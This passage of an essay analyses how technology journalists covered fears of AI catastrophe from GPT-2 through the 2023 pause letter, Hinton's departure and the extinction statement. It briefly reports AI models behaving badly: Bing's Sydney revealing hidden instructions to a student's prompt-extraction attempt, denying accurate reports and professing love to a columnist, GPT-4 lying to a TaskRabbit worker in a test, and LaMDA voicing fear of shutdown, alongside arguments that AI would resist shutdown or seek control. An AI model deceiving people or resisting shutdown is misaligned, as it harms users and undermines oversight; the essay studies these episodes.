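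One Gizmodo article shows how the confusion arose. Its writer recalled in the second paragraph that Musk thought AI the "biggest existential threat" to humanity and added that OpenAI's researchers "appear to share his concerns", but the concerns listed further down were phishing, impersonation, harassment and fake news. BetaNews and TechRadar also introduced OpenAI as a company backed by Musk, who had left its board a year earlier. His name had been associated with existential risk since 2014, and it now appeared in stories about misuse. Even a careful VentureBeat column on whether laboratories should publish such work quoted an old interview in which Tegmark compared AI to fire and called superintelligence a "way more powerful technology", though nobody had suggested that GPT-2 was a step towards losing control of a superintelligence.

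The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later called one such headline "overwrought", though she found the system's text "astoundingly humanlike".

### Was it a publicity stunt?

Many AI researchers thought so. Mark Riedl, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote in a tweet collected by Packt Hub that OpenAI got to "talk about saving the world by ramping up the fear of AI" while making its work look more impressive and stopping anyone from checking it. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, made the same charge, and LeCun asked on Twitter whether people should stop having babies, since any new human might spread fake news. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected more to OpenAI's selective access than to the secrecy itself. Journalists had tried the full model but academics had not, so independent experts could not say "how advanced or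 scary" it was. EFF also complained of "existential fear-mongering about vague threats".

The Next Web published the harshest article in the trade press. Its writer mocked the idea that a bigger text generator was an existential threat, and argued that "Whether intentional or not", OpenAI had "manipulated the press" by sending reporters an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of publishing any such system. OpenAI's representatives replied that they had never meant that GPT-2 was known to be dangerous, only that they weren't sure it was safe, and that their concern was with text generators in general. The writer also blamed journalists for putting shallow headlines on mostly solid reporting, and compared the affair to the story of the Facebook chatbots. The comparison fits the headlines, but Facebook had never suggested in 2017 that its bots were dangerous. The writer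 did not mention that The Next Web's own first headline had called GPT-2 "scary good".

Researchers disagreed about whether there was anything new to hide. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, accepted that the method was not new, because GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of an earlier model. But he thought colleagues who saw nothing worth reporting had missed the point, because every layperson he had talked to was amazed. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern, who disclosed the connection, recalled searching the output of his own dialogue system in 2016 for a single plausible sentence.

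Howard also considered what withholding GPT-2 would achieve. A server with eight graphics processors cost about $5,300 a month to rent, and he estimated that ten of them could train a copy of the model in a month, for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with mistakes. A government planning to disrupt an election could easily pay this, but a small university group could not. Withholding the model would therefore delay most of the people who might build defences and barely slow the most serious attacker. But it also gave everyone a few months' warning, and he did not know which consideration was stronger.

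OpenAI defended itself partly by arguing that caution should come first. Dario Amodei, its research director, told two Facebook researchers that the designers of social networks had not considered what the networks might do to democracy, "and now we're paying the price". Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, also of OpenAI, said they were not confident that good uses would outweigh bad ones. In August, Clark gave a longer-term reason in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He said that if researchers ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can, they would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that none existed.

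Clark's argument is a fairly good answer to the charge of exaggeration, since a rehearsal doesn't require the model to be dangerous. But a rehearsal should be announced as one, and the February announcement emphasized fake news and touched on general intelligence only in a passing reference to the company's charter. The evidence on motive is mixed. Staff wanted to shape the discussion and chose journalists as the first audience, but they also expected to suffer for it, and did. Shevlane best explains why researchers heard a boast. A laboratory can justify holding back a model only by arguing that it can do something new, and in a field where researchers compete for credit, this is also a claim to a breakthrough.

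### The full release

OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. By then, it reported, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Some of them, including the AI company Hugging Face, also held back their largest models, but others did not. Two graduates of Brown University put their own full-sized copy online in August. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out in an interview for *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) that security researchers who find a software flaw often keep it secret for only about a month. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model. Its chief scientist, Richard Socher, had said in February that people did not need AI to create fake news.

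On 5 November OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2. In a Cornell University survey, people had rated the credibility of its text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version released in August, so OpenAI saw little extra risk. It had also found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". However, a partner institute had shown that extremists could train the model to produce propaganda, and OpenAI's detection program caught only about 95 percent of the full model's text. The lack of visible abuse over nine months suggests that the fears of February were premature, but this is limited evidence because for most of that time would-be abusers had only the smaller versions and a few copies. Shevlane estimates that the staged release delayed the public release of a comparable model by four to seven months.

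By then the headlines were harsher. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous* reproduced The Verge's title without its last words, "To Share". In February "too dangerous" had been the press's summary of OpenAI's position, but the press now treated it as a quotation that OpenAI had to live down. HotHardware, which had used Skynet in a headline about Musk's gift in 2015, presented the danger as established fact in *OpenAI's Dangerous Text-Generating AI Goes Live* (2019). Naked Security, the news blog of the security company Sophos (2019), was more relaxed and summed up OpenAI's message as "So far, so good".

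### MIT Technology Review looks inside OpenAI

In March 2019, between the first announcement and the full release of GPT-2, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money and pay them a limited profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. On 17 February 2020, MIT Technology Review published a profile of OpenAI by Karen Hao, *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*.

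Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office and interviewed nearly three dozen people. Earlier trade articles had mostly reported the fear of AI catastrophe as somebody's opinion, but Hao reported on an organisation that had built its rules around that fear. OpenAI's charter committed it to stop competing with any careful rival that came close to general intelligence first, and to help that rival instead. Its leaders had tied pay partly to how well employees absorbed the charter. Hao contrasted these commitments with the growing secrecy, fierce competitiveness and constant need for money she had found. She also obtained an internal document on communications strategy that advised treating machine-learning researchers as an audience to manage and antagonising them only on purpose. A Rutgers University researcher told her that with GPT-2 the company had seemed to be trying "to capitalize off of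 panic around AI".

None of the five stances describes this article well. Hao asked whether people who said they were protecting humanity were behaving accordingly, and the answer was useful to readers whether or not they feared superintelligence. She did not mock, rebut or endorse that fear. She quoted people who doubted that general intelligence was possible, but the profile did not depend on their being right. Musk responded on Twitter that OpenAI should be more open and that his confidence in Amodei on safety was "not high".

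### GPT-3: a stronger system and less alarm

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. This time the company kept the model on its own servers and let selected developers use it through an interface, with a paid product to follow. Reporters who had covered GPT-2 as a model withheld because of its dangers could now write about GPT-3 as a service with a waiting list.

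GPT-3 seems to have prompted less writing about catastrophe than GPT-2 had, which suggests that a new system was not enough by itself to make journalists write about it. In June 2020 TechCrunch covered the interface as a general-purpose tool for businesses. The Genetic Literacy Project, a science site, shared an article titled *Concerned about 'fake news'?* (2020), which repeated the previous year's worry and added the coming presidential election. In July MIT Technology Review ran *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, which began with a developer's remark that using it "feels like seeing the future". The subheading read that the model "won't bring us closer to true intelligence". This dismissed a premise of the worry about catastrophe, but not the worry itself. The confident prediction aged badly, because OpenAI built ChatGPT on a descendant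 of GPT-3 two years later.

Bias was the other main subject. OpenAI's paper reported that for 83 percent of the 388 occupations tested, GPT-3 was more likely to follow the occupation with a word for a man than with one for a woman. In early 2021, Abubakar Abid and colleagues at Stanford University gave it the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" a hundred times, and 66 of the completions involved violence. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could test for these harms, so reporters didn't have to imagine them. The Verge's long article in July 2020 combined the two themes, calling the system "astonishingly powerful, but still fighting its flaws".

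OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also played down the excitement. He tweeted in July 2020 that "The GPT-3 hype is way too much" and that the system made very silly mistakes. OpenAI had given journalists a reason to write about danger in February 2019, but in 2020 it directed their attention to products and limits. A few prominent articles can't establish a trend, but they fit the idea that reporters responded more to what OpenAI said about its models than to what the models could do.

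The people most worried about catastrophe reacted differently. On LessWrong, Andy Jones argued in July that GPT-3 might trigger projects a hundred times larger, because companies had just learned that spending more on the same method worked, and they had plenty left to spend. Russell had made the same point about AlphaGo, that known techniques might be stronger than anyone had thought. The trade press gave this argument little space in its coverage of GPT-3.

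Talk of AI catastrophe again came from the general press. On 8 September The Guardian published an essay by GPT-3 under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The editors had told the program to explain why people have nothing to fear from AI, and had supplied an opening that mentioned Hawking's warning about the end of the human race. They then assembled the essay from eight attempts. The Next Web attacked it the same day as an example of everything wrong with media hype about AI, though trade sites had readily run this kind of story in 2015.

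### Timnit Gebru leaves Google

By 2020 Gebru, whose tests of face recognition had become the standard evidence of bias in AI, led Google's team on the ethics of AI with Margaret Mitchell. That autumn Gebru and six others, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote a paper on large language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. Google's managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She set conditions for doing so and offered to discuss a leaving date if they refused. On 2 December she announced that Google had fired her. Google said that the paper had fallen short of its standards and that it had accepted her resignation. More than two thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest, and in February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell.

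MIT Technology Review obtained the paper within days and summarised its four dangers. Training ever larger models uses a great deal of energy and money. The collections of web text are too large for anyone to check properly, and they contain racist and sexist language. The interest in larger models draws researchers away from methods that might lead to real understanding. And people easily mistake fluent text for the words of someone who means them. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* gave critics a phrase for a program that stitches likely words together without reference to meaning.

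The reports of December 2020 mostly dealt with a researcher, an employer and academic freedom, so the affair did not begin as redirection, but it strengthened redirection in three ways. It gave the harms a story with a recognisable conflict, in which a powerful company seemed to be silencing its own expert. It also gave reporters well-known experts on those harms who did not work for the laboratories and could comment on any later AI story. Finally, the harms concerned the same systems that people worried about catastrophe were watching, so a reporter writing about language models could choose between two sets of critics. In 2017 the redirecting articles had contrasted Musk's distant superintelligence with face recognition and job losses, which involved different technologies, but from 2020 both camps were arguing about language models.

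In 2019 researchers had accused a company of exaggerating the risks of a language model for publicity, and in the 2020 dispute they accused another company of suppressing a paper on such risks. Both accusations can be true, because a company may benefit when people think its technology is dangerously powerful but suffer when they think it is prejudiced. This is a reason to ask which risks a company prefers to discuss.

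### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Google demonstrated its conversational model LaMDA in May 2021 by having it answer questions as if it were the dwarf planet Pluto. That autumn Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began testing whether it would produce hateful language. He came to believe it was sentient, meaning it could feel. On 11 June 2022 The Washington Post published his story, and he posted an edited conversation in which LaMDA said that being turned off would be "exactly like death for me". Google had already put him on paid leave for breaking confidentiality, and dismissed him in July.

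The trade press did not believe him. The Verge reported that Google had suspended an engineer "who claims" its system was sentient, and most outlets included Google's reply that its specialists had reviewed the evidence and found it did not support his claim. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, called the idea "nonsense on stilts" and explained that such systems match patterns in enormous amounts of text.

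They had good reasons. LaMDA had learned from human conversation, in which people say that they are afraid to die, so a language model would produce the sentence whether or not it felt anything. Lemoine had also asked leading questions, beginning with one that assumed LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient. When the Post's reporter asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine replied that she had got the answer she wanted, which was true of him as well. The blogger Janelle Shane made the same point by interviewing GPT-3 about being a squirrel and getting fluent answers. A machine's own testimony is no use for deciding whether it can feel, though none of this proves that it can't.

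But whether LaMDA could feel has almost nothing to do with whether such a system could be dangerous. The fear of catastrophe concerns what a machine can do and what goals it pursues, and Bostrom's argument works just as well if a superintelligence has no conscious experience. Facebook's bargaining programs had learned to bluff without feeling anything, and a sentient system might be harmless. Lemoine himself mainly worried that people would harm LaMDA. He wanted Google to ask for its consent before running experiments, and he tried to find it a lawyer.

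Readers knew the fear of being switched off from HAL in *2001*, which made the two questions easy to confuse. In the film, the computer's dread and its murders belong together. In Bostrom's argument, a machine would resist being switched off without any dread, because it can't reach its goal once it is off. LaMDA had only produced a sentence about fear in reply to a question about fear, and nobody reported that it had tried to stop anyone from doing anything. The OSNews contributor who thought in 2014 that only a sentient machine could be evil would have found the week's coverage reassuring, for the wrong reason. Articles that proved LaMDA was "only" predicting words could leave readers thinking that such a system can't do serious harm, although OpenAI had withheld GPT-2, which also predicted words, because of the harm it might do.

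Wired first dismissed the claim that LaMDA was sentient, then covered what the claim distracted people from. In "LaMDA and the Sentient AI Trap", Khari Johnson reported the view of Gebru and others that arguments about a chatbot's soul drew attention away from the real problems of AI, such as bias and the concentration of power. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell made their own case in The Washington Post on 17 June. They pointed out that their paper had warned Google that people would see a mind behind fluent text, the fourth danger it listed. This was the first of the present harms on their list to become a worldwide news story, and the person affected was a Google engineer whose job was to test the system.

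## November 2022 to December 2023: from ChatGPT to the extinction statement and the "doomer" label

On 30 November 2022, four months after Google dismissed Lemoine, OpenAI put ChatGPT online, giving anyone with a web browser free access to a program much like the one he had tested. ChatGPT ran on a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on people's rankings of its answers so that it would follow instructions and hold a conversation.

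The first trade reports on ChatGPT dealt with how well it worked. In its headline, MIT Technology Review called it "slick" but said it "still spews nonsense". The Verge found that it could write sitcom scripts but was "still easily tricked", and Ars Technica promised "amusing results". None of the three headlines alludes to catastrophe. They are calmer than many of the headlines about GPT-2, which hardly anyone could use.

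*How the media is covering ChatGPT*, an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, found that online news coverage of ChatGPT grew sharply only in January and February 2023. By then BuzzFeed had announced plans to use ChatGPT to produce content, Microsoft had built a chatbot into its search engine Bing, and Google had announced a rival called Bard. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told the magazine that coverage of the technology "tends to be led by what the companies say".

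### Sydney

Microsoft introduced the new Bing on 7 February. Within days a student, Kevin Liu, got the chatbot to reveal its developers' instructions, which included its code name, Sydney. Ars Technica reported this, and when users showed Bing the report, its replies called the report false. Ars Technica then ran the headline "AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article". The Verge's James Vincent called the chatbot "an emotionally manipulative liar" and added that people loved it. These writers mocked the product and did not discuss catastrophe.

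On 16 February The New York Times published columnist Kevin Roose's account of a two-hour conversation with Bing, in which the chatbot professed love for him and told him to leave his wife. Murray's timeline for the University of California quotes it as saying "You're married, but you love me." Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that a company normally fixes a bug and apologises to the customer who found it, but this bug had become one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history. Techdirt's opinion post *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* dates the start of a "headline competition" to that point.

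The trade press's explanation for LaMDA also applied to Sydney. A model trained on human writing will produce declarations of love, and Roose had pressed Sydney to describe its hidden self. Vincent compared the affair to the mirror test, in which an animal has to recognise its own reflection, and wrote that very smart people kept failing it. Paris Martineau, a reporter at the technology news site The Information, suggested to CJR that newsrooms ban language that treats chatbots as people.

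LaMDA, however, had been talking to a tester, while Microsoft released Sydney to the public and then found that it threatened and insulted people, a difference that matters to the argument about control. Microsoft said that very long conversations confused the model, and it limited them to five exchanges. Sydney did little harm because it could only produce text. But people who worried about catastrophe noticed that competition with Google had led a large company to release a system it could not predict. Most coverage focused on the chatbot's supposed feelings, which made that point easy to miss.

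A month later OpenAI released GPT-4, along with a document describing its tests. In one, outside testers checked whether the model could get help from people. With a researcher assisting, it persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, by claiming to have poor eyesight. The deception was minor, but it became a standard example in the arguments that followed.

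### The pause letter

On 29 March FLI published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories wrote that the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate all jobs, develop minds that might replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilisation. Only the last two are fears of catastrophe, and the word "extinction" does not appear in the letter.

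As with GPT-2, the table counts a headline or opening as taking a stance only if it mentions or alludes to loss of control, mass death or a threat to humanity as a whole. The Verge's opening is preserved in a repost on the blog Joe.My.God. The other stories are Gizmodo's *500 Top Technologists and Elon Musk Demand Immediate Pause of Advanced AI Systems*; SiliconANGLE's *Tech executives, researchers and others call for pause on cutting-edge AI model development* (2023); ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*; Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs*; The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio*; PC Gamer's *Tech luminaries including Musk and Wozniak beg AI pioneers to hit the brakes*; and the trade site Telecoms.com's *AI reaches an inflection point with call to pause development* (2023).

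| Outlet and key words | Stance of headline | Stance of opening |
|---|---|---|
| The Verge, "giant AI experiments" | None | Relay |
| Gizmodo, "Demand Immediate Pause" | None | Relay |
| SiliconANGLE, "call for pause" | None | None |
| ITPro, "out-of-control" | None; relay under a looser rule | None |
| Computing, "pause development" | None | Relay |
| The Decoder, "call for AI pause" | None | Relay |
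| PC Gamer, "hit the brakes" | None | Relay |
| Telecoms.com, "inflection point" | None | Relay |

Most of the headlines were about the proposed pause, and the articles gave the reason for it in their first lines. A few editors put the fear in the headline. Ars Technica quoted "loss of control", and InformationWeek, a magazine for IT managers, ran Snider's *Citing Risks to Humanity, AI and Tech Leaders Demand Pause on AI Research*. None of these outlets joked about the fear in its headline, and none endorsed it there. When Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015, six of eight headlines had been jokes about Skynet, killer robots and the like. Musk signed this letter too, but so did Yoshua Bengio, who by then had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In 2015 Bengio had worried about the effects of such warnings.

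The two writers who went furthest in voicing the fear themselves did so lower in their articles. The Telecoms.com writer thought the pause "probably futile" and doubted that anyone could trust governments to run one, but also treated "the Terminator/Matrix implications" of machines much cleverer than people as a subject that deserved discussion, and warned that time for global guardrails was running out. Earlier writers had used The Terminator to make the worry look silly, while this one came close to adopting the worry and used the film as shorthand for a danger worth taking seriously.

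Casey Newton, who had covered technology companies for The Verge, backed FLI's proposed pause in his newsletter, Platformer. In *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, he wrote that he did not know whether AI would cause the havoc "some alarmists are now predicting". His reasons were a fake photograph of the Pope in a white puffer coat, which had fooled him, the dismissal of ethics staff at large technology companies, and his experience of covering social media, where harm spread faster than anyone could moderate it. He also wrote that technology journalism is good at covering innovation and immediate disruption but "less adept" at thinking about how a technology changes society.

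That week, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of research on controlling superintelligence, wrote in Time that he had not signed the letter because it understated the danger. He wanted an indefinite worldwide shutdown, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres. Slashdot relayed the essay under its original title, *'Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need To Shut It All Down'*, and the post drew 352 comments.

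### The counterweights of 2023

In 2015, reporters who wanted a second opinion on AI catastrophe went to people who built AI, such as Ng and LeCun, who said it was too far off to matter. When covering the pause letter, several reporters instead went to critics of the AI companies.

Gizmodo interviewed Stuart Russell, who had signed, and contrasted his views with those of Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and the linguist Emily Bender, who had not. Russell repeated Price's comparison of humanity with gorillas. He also made an argument that journalists could not have printed in 2012. He said nobody knows what goes on among the roughly one trillion parameters of such a model, so nobody knows whether it has developed its own goals "so as to better imitate humans". The people who wrote the training text had goals, and a program might predict their words better by working out what people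 with goals would do next.

Myers West replied that language models imitate the form of human language without understanding it. Bender told Gizmodo that their output has "no grounding in any commitment to truth" and could bury reliable information. Both statements can be true, but neither answers Russell, who was asking what goals the system might pursue, whether or not it understands language. His argument was weak too, since he offered ignorance as a reason for alarm and had no evidence that any such goals existed. Gizmodo did not resolve the disagreement and moved on to biased outputs, invented facts and secret training data, on which both sides wanted regulation. Its writer said that nobody needs to believe in a real-world Terminator to worry about AI.

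Other outlets questioned whether a pause would work. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told CIO Dive, a news site for technology executives, that the letter was vague and that nobody would agree on when development could restart. Krishna Gade, who runs the AI monitoring company Fiddler, supported the letter but doubted that a pause would succeed. Neither disputed the worry behind it. The Decoder quoted no critics, and Snider quoted Gary Marcus, a signatory who repeated the letter's warning.

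The harshest reply came on 31 March from Bender, Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a co-author, whose paper on stochastic parrots FLI had cited in the letter's first footnote as evidence of risk. They answered that the harms come from what companies are doing now, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power, and that talk of "powerful digital minds" advertises the products while drawing attention away from those responsible. TechCrunch's headline about their statement included the words "ignores the actual harms". According to Platformer, Bender had already called the letter a "hot mess" and argued that such "doomer-ism" benefits AI companies by making them seem more powerful than they are.

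FLI answered the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its staff listed discrimination, misinformation, job losses and concentrated economic power as harms that also deserved work. They pointed to their support for the European Union's AI Act and said that the two kinds of problem "are not mutually exclusive". On hype, they wrote that general AI might come sooner than many had expected, but conceded, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." They added that criminals could misuse existing systems even if general AI never came.

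FLI's answer shows that one organisation can care about both, but not that legislators and editors can attend to both, which is what the critics doubted. Joy Buolamwini, whose tests of face recognition had shaped the earlier debate, argued that October that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts money and legislative time away from the existing ones. Gizmodo's article is slight evidence against her, because a story about FLI's letter gave much of its space to present harms. But Gizmodo's writer had to seek out people who disagreed with the letter, and The Decoder's story has no such passage.

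FLI's published list of signatories included people who had not signed the letter. Someone had shared it on social media before its release, and pranksters had added the false names. FLI said it had removed them and improved its checks. Newton mentioned the false names, along with a Forbes report on Musk's funding of FLI, but was still persuaded.

The laboratories did not pause. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), published six months after the letter, concluded that FLI had lost that battle but that the letter had "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears". Max Tegmark of FLI said in a newsletter interview, reposted on AIPressRoom, that the main purpose had been to make people feel safe voicing such concerns, and he considered that part a success. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI Development* (2023)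 put the number of signatories above 30,000 and said the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk".

### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun for their work on deep learning. Since 2014, critics of Musk and Hawking had complained that the people worried about AI were not AI researchers, but this could not be said of Hinton.

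The trade press mostly used Hinton's nickname. The Verge's headline was "'Godfather of AI' quits Google with regrets and fears about his life's work", while Ars Technica reported in its headline that he had left "to speak freely". CJR's examples of alarmism included a headline in which the godfather said that AI "could kill humans and there might be no way to stop it". Hinton said on Twitter that he had not left to criticise Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

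MIT Technology Review had interviewed Hinton at his home a few days earlier, and Will Douglas Heaven's article about the interview explained why Hinton had changed his mind. For decades he had built neural networks to learn how the brain works, and had assumed that making them more like brains would make them better. He now suspected that they already learned in a better way than brains do. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the largest language models had at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. Also, if a thousand copies of a digital model each study something different, engineers can combine the changes to their parameters so that every copy knows all of it, whereas people have to teach one another slowly with words.

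Hinton inferred that machines more intelligent than people could arrive much sooner than the 30 to 50 years he had once expected. In 2015, Ng had taken the amount of text that translation systems needed as a sign that the brain had a method AI lacked. Hinton argued instead that people learn new tasks quickly only because they have already learned so much, and that a large trained model can also pick up a new task from a few examples. He based this part of his case on observation. His account of how such a machine would take control was more speculative, and it repeated an old argument that a system with almost any goal will find that more control helps it reach that goal.

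Headlines called Hinton the "godfather" of AI but left out his reasoning. His departure from Google also exposed an old grievance over how the company had forced out Gebru. He told CNN that the concerns she had raised were less "existentially serious" than machines taking over. Meredith Whittaker, the co-founder of AI Now who by then ran the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, criticised him in Fast Company for having said so little at the time.

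News stories about people leaving a laboratory to warn about it have since become familiar. When a post by Jacob Coxon went viral in September 2026, Fortune (2026) compared it with the departures of Hinton, Jan Leike (from OpenAI in 2024) and Mrinank Sharma (from Anthropic in February 2026).

### Twenty-two words

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a short statement saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center listed Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories, whom it called a "historic coalition".

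The statement was deliberately short. According to the interviewer in CJR's *Q&A: John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told The New York Times that the signatories did not agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. He said he had not wanted to list 30 possible interventions because a long list "dilutes the message". Reporters could summarise the pause letter as a proposal and mention the fear second, but the extinction statement gave them only the fear to summarise.

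In the trade press, IT Brew (2023), a newsletter for IT workers, and the hardware site TechSpot covered the statement because of who had signed it. Bova (2023) covered it for the business magazine Entrepreneur in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*. *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, from the general magazine Popular Science, is included for comparison.

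| Outlet and key words | Stance of headline | Stance of opening |
|---|---|---|
| The Verge, "warn against 'risk of extinction'" | Relay | Relay |
| Wired, "Runaway AI Is an Extinction Risk, Experts Warn" | Relay | Relay |
| Ars Technica, "OpenAI execs warn" | Relay | Relay |
| TechCrunch, "AI giants back warning" | Relay | Relay, weary |
| IT Brew, "ushering in risk of extinction" | Relay | Relay, with irony about the signatories |
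| TechSpot, "extinction risk" | Relay | Relay, weary |
| Bova, "Terrifying" | Relay, close to adoption | Relay, plus "Yikes" |
| Popular Science, "more of the same hype" | Dismissal | Relay |

The trade headlines all repeated the warning, and reporters expressed nearly all their judgement through the tone of their openings. TechCrunch's Natasha Lomas introduced the statement as yet another "headline-grabbing" intervention, and TechSpot's writer began with "another day, another warning". IT Brew's writer observed that the signatories read like a "who's who of corporate leaders" building the technology they were warning about. These reporters no longer found the warning absurd, but they were tired of it and suspicious of the people giving it.

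Bova's article is the hardest to classify. "Terrifying" is the magazine's own word, so a strict coder might code the headline as adoption. But the article doesn't argue that AI could cause extinction, and "Yikes" may be a reaction to the sentence rather than to the danger.

TechSpot also listed the risks on the centre's website, which were broader than the statement suggests. They included terrorists using drug-discovery software to design chemical weapons, and misinformation that leaves societies unable to make decisions. Only one, that systems might find "novel ways to pursue their goals" at people's expense, resembles Bostrom's argument. Another, which the centre called enfeeblement, is the slow catastrophe that Joy had described in Wired in 2000, in which people come to depend on machines for everything. In this case the film reference came from the centre itself, which illustrated enfeeblement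 with the cartoon film *WALL-E*.

Someone could therefore sign because they worried about engineered plagues, without ever having worried about a machine escaping control. This helps explain how Hendrycks gathered so many signatures, and it makes the statement weaker evidence that hundreds of experts shared one fear.

Ars Technica also quoted Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, who compared the statement to sleight of hand. She argued that listing a hypothetical risk alongside pandemics, which the public remembered vividly, gives that risk unearned credibility. The general press had fewer reservations. Time's issue of 12 June had "The End of Humanity" on its cover, and British newspapers reported that an adviser to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, thought AI could be powerful enough to kill many people within two years. In one of the cartoons that Nerlich describes, a man in a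 pub is consoled that nobody needs to worry about climate change any more.

### Trend pieces and the word "doomer"

By the middle of June the worry was familiar enough that reporters were writing about how it had spread. *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, Heaven's article in MIT Technology Review two weeks after the statement, began with "Who's afraid of the big bad bots?" and asked how so many well-known people had come to say that they were. A meme, in the original sense, is an idea that spreads because people copy it, whether or not it is true. Whittaker explained the spread by saying that ghost stories are contagious. The magazine's newsletter, reposted on OODA Loop, said that in six months public discussion had moved from chatbots writing funny sea shanties to human extinction, and that a once extreme view was now "a mainstream talking point".

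An essay in Fast Company Middle East linked the spread of fears of AI catastrophe to longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions. On this view, if trillions of people might live in the future, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, and even a small chance of it can matter more than a likely nuclear war. The essay offered the "cynical take" that the philosopher William MacAskill needed a risk that was neither obvious nor absurd to sell his 2022 book on longtermism, and that AI fit.

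These accounts help explain how the worry spread, but they leave open whether it is correct, since a true idea can also spread by imitation and book tours. Their critics were right to complain when articles about the spread replaced articles about the argument. Still, Tegmark's account of the pause letter partly supports the trend pieces. He too thought that many people had held back for fear of how they would look, and that seeing others speak encouraged them.

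MIT Technology Review, for example, covered fears of AI catastrophe without endorsing them. Within five months it ran Hinton's reasons at length, Heaven's trend piece, the newsletter and an interview with Tegmark. Each piece attributes the fears to other people, and several quote people who think them misguided. In 2016 the magazine had published Etzioni's "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". A reader who saw the titles could easily suppose that it had since come to share the fears, but it had changed its view of what was news.

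The label "doomer" spread along with the trend pieces. In the 2000s, people who expected oil to run out had called one another doomers. A week after Hinton's departure, Wired ran the headline "What Really Made Geoffrey Hinton Into an AI Doomer", though Hinton was unsure how likely a catastrophe was. Hendrycks accepted the word. Popular Science reported that he described the statement as a "coming out" and said it was a misconception that there were only "a handful of doomers". In October an essay on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security (2023), sorted the AI debate into camps by their vocabulary and called the loudest "the Doomsayers".

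The word "doomer" was convenient for headlines, but it grouped together people with very different views. Yudkowsky expected nearly everyone to die and wanted a worldwide shutdown. Altman had signed the extinction statement and was selling subscriptions to GPT-4. Bengio wanted regulation and more research. Martin Rees, a founder of the Cambridge centre, wrote in June that AI "won't herald the death of humanity", although it posed a threat on the scale of a pandemic. Nerlich notes that one might take Rees for a "doomster", but that Rees considers human stupidity the more likely danger. He did not fit in articles that set "doomers" against optimists, and Gebru hardly did. She thought AI was doing serious harm but did not believe in the apocalypse.

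The same vocabulary hid the bad feeling between people who worked on present harms and those who worked on future ones. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a talk that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave in November 2022. Aaronson had thought that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing until he learned that the two communities despise each other. He compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*.

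### Who gains from a warning?

On 6 June Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published "Why AI Will Save the World" on the firm's site. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that it is a "category error" to think it will decide to kill anyone. AI is not alive, he wrote, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. This argument works better against the films than against Bostrom's book, in which the machine doesn't need to be alive to be dangerous.

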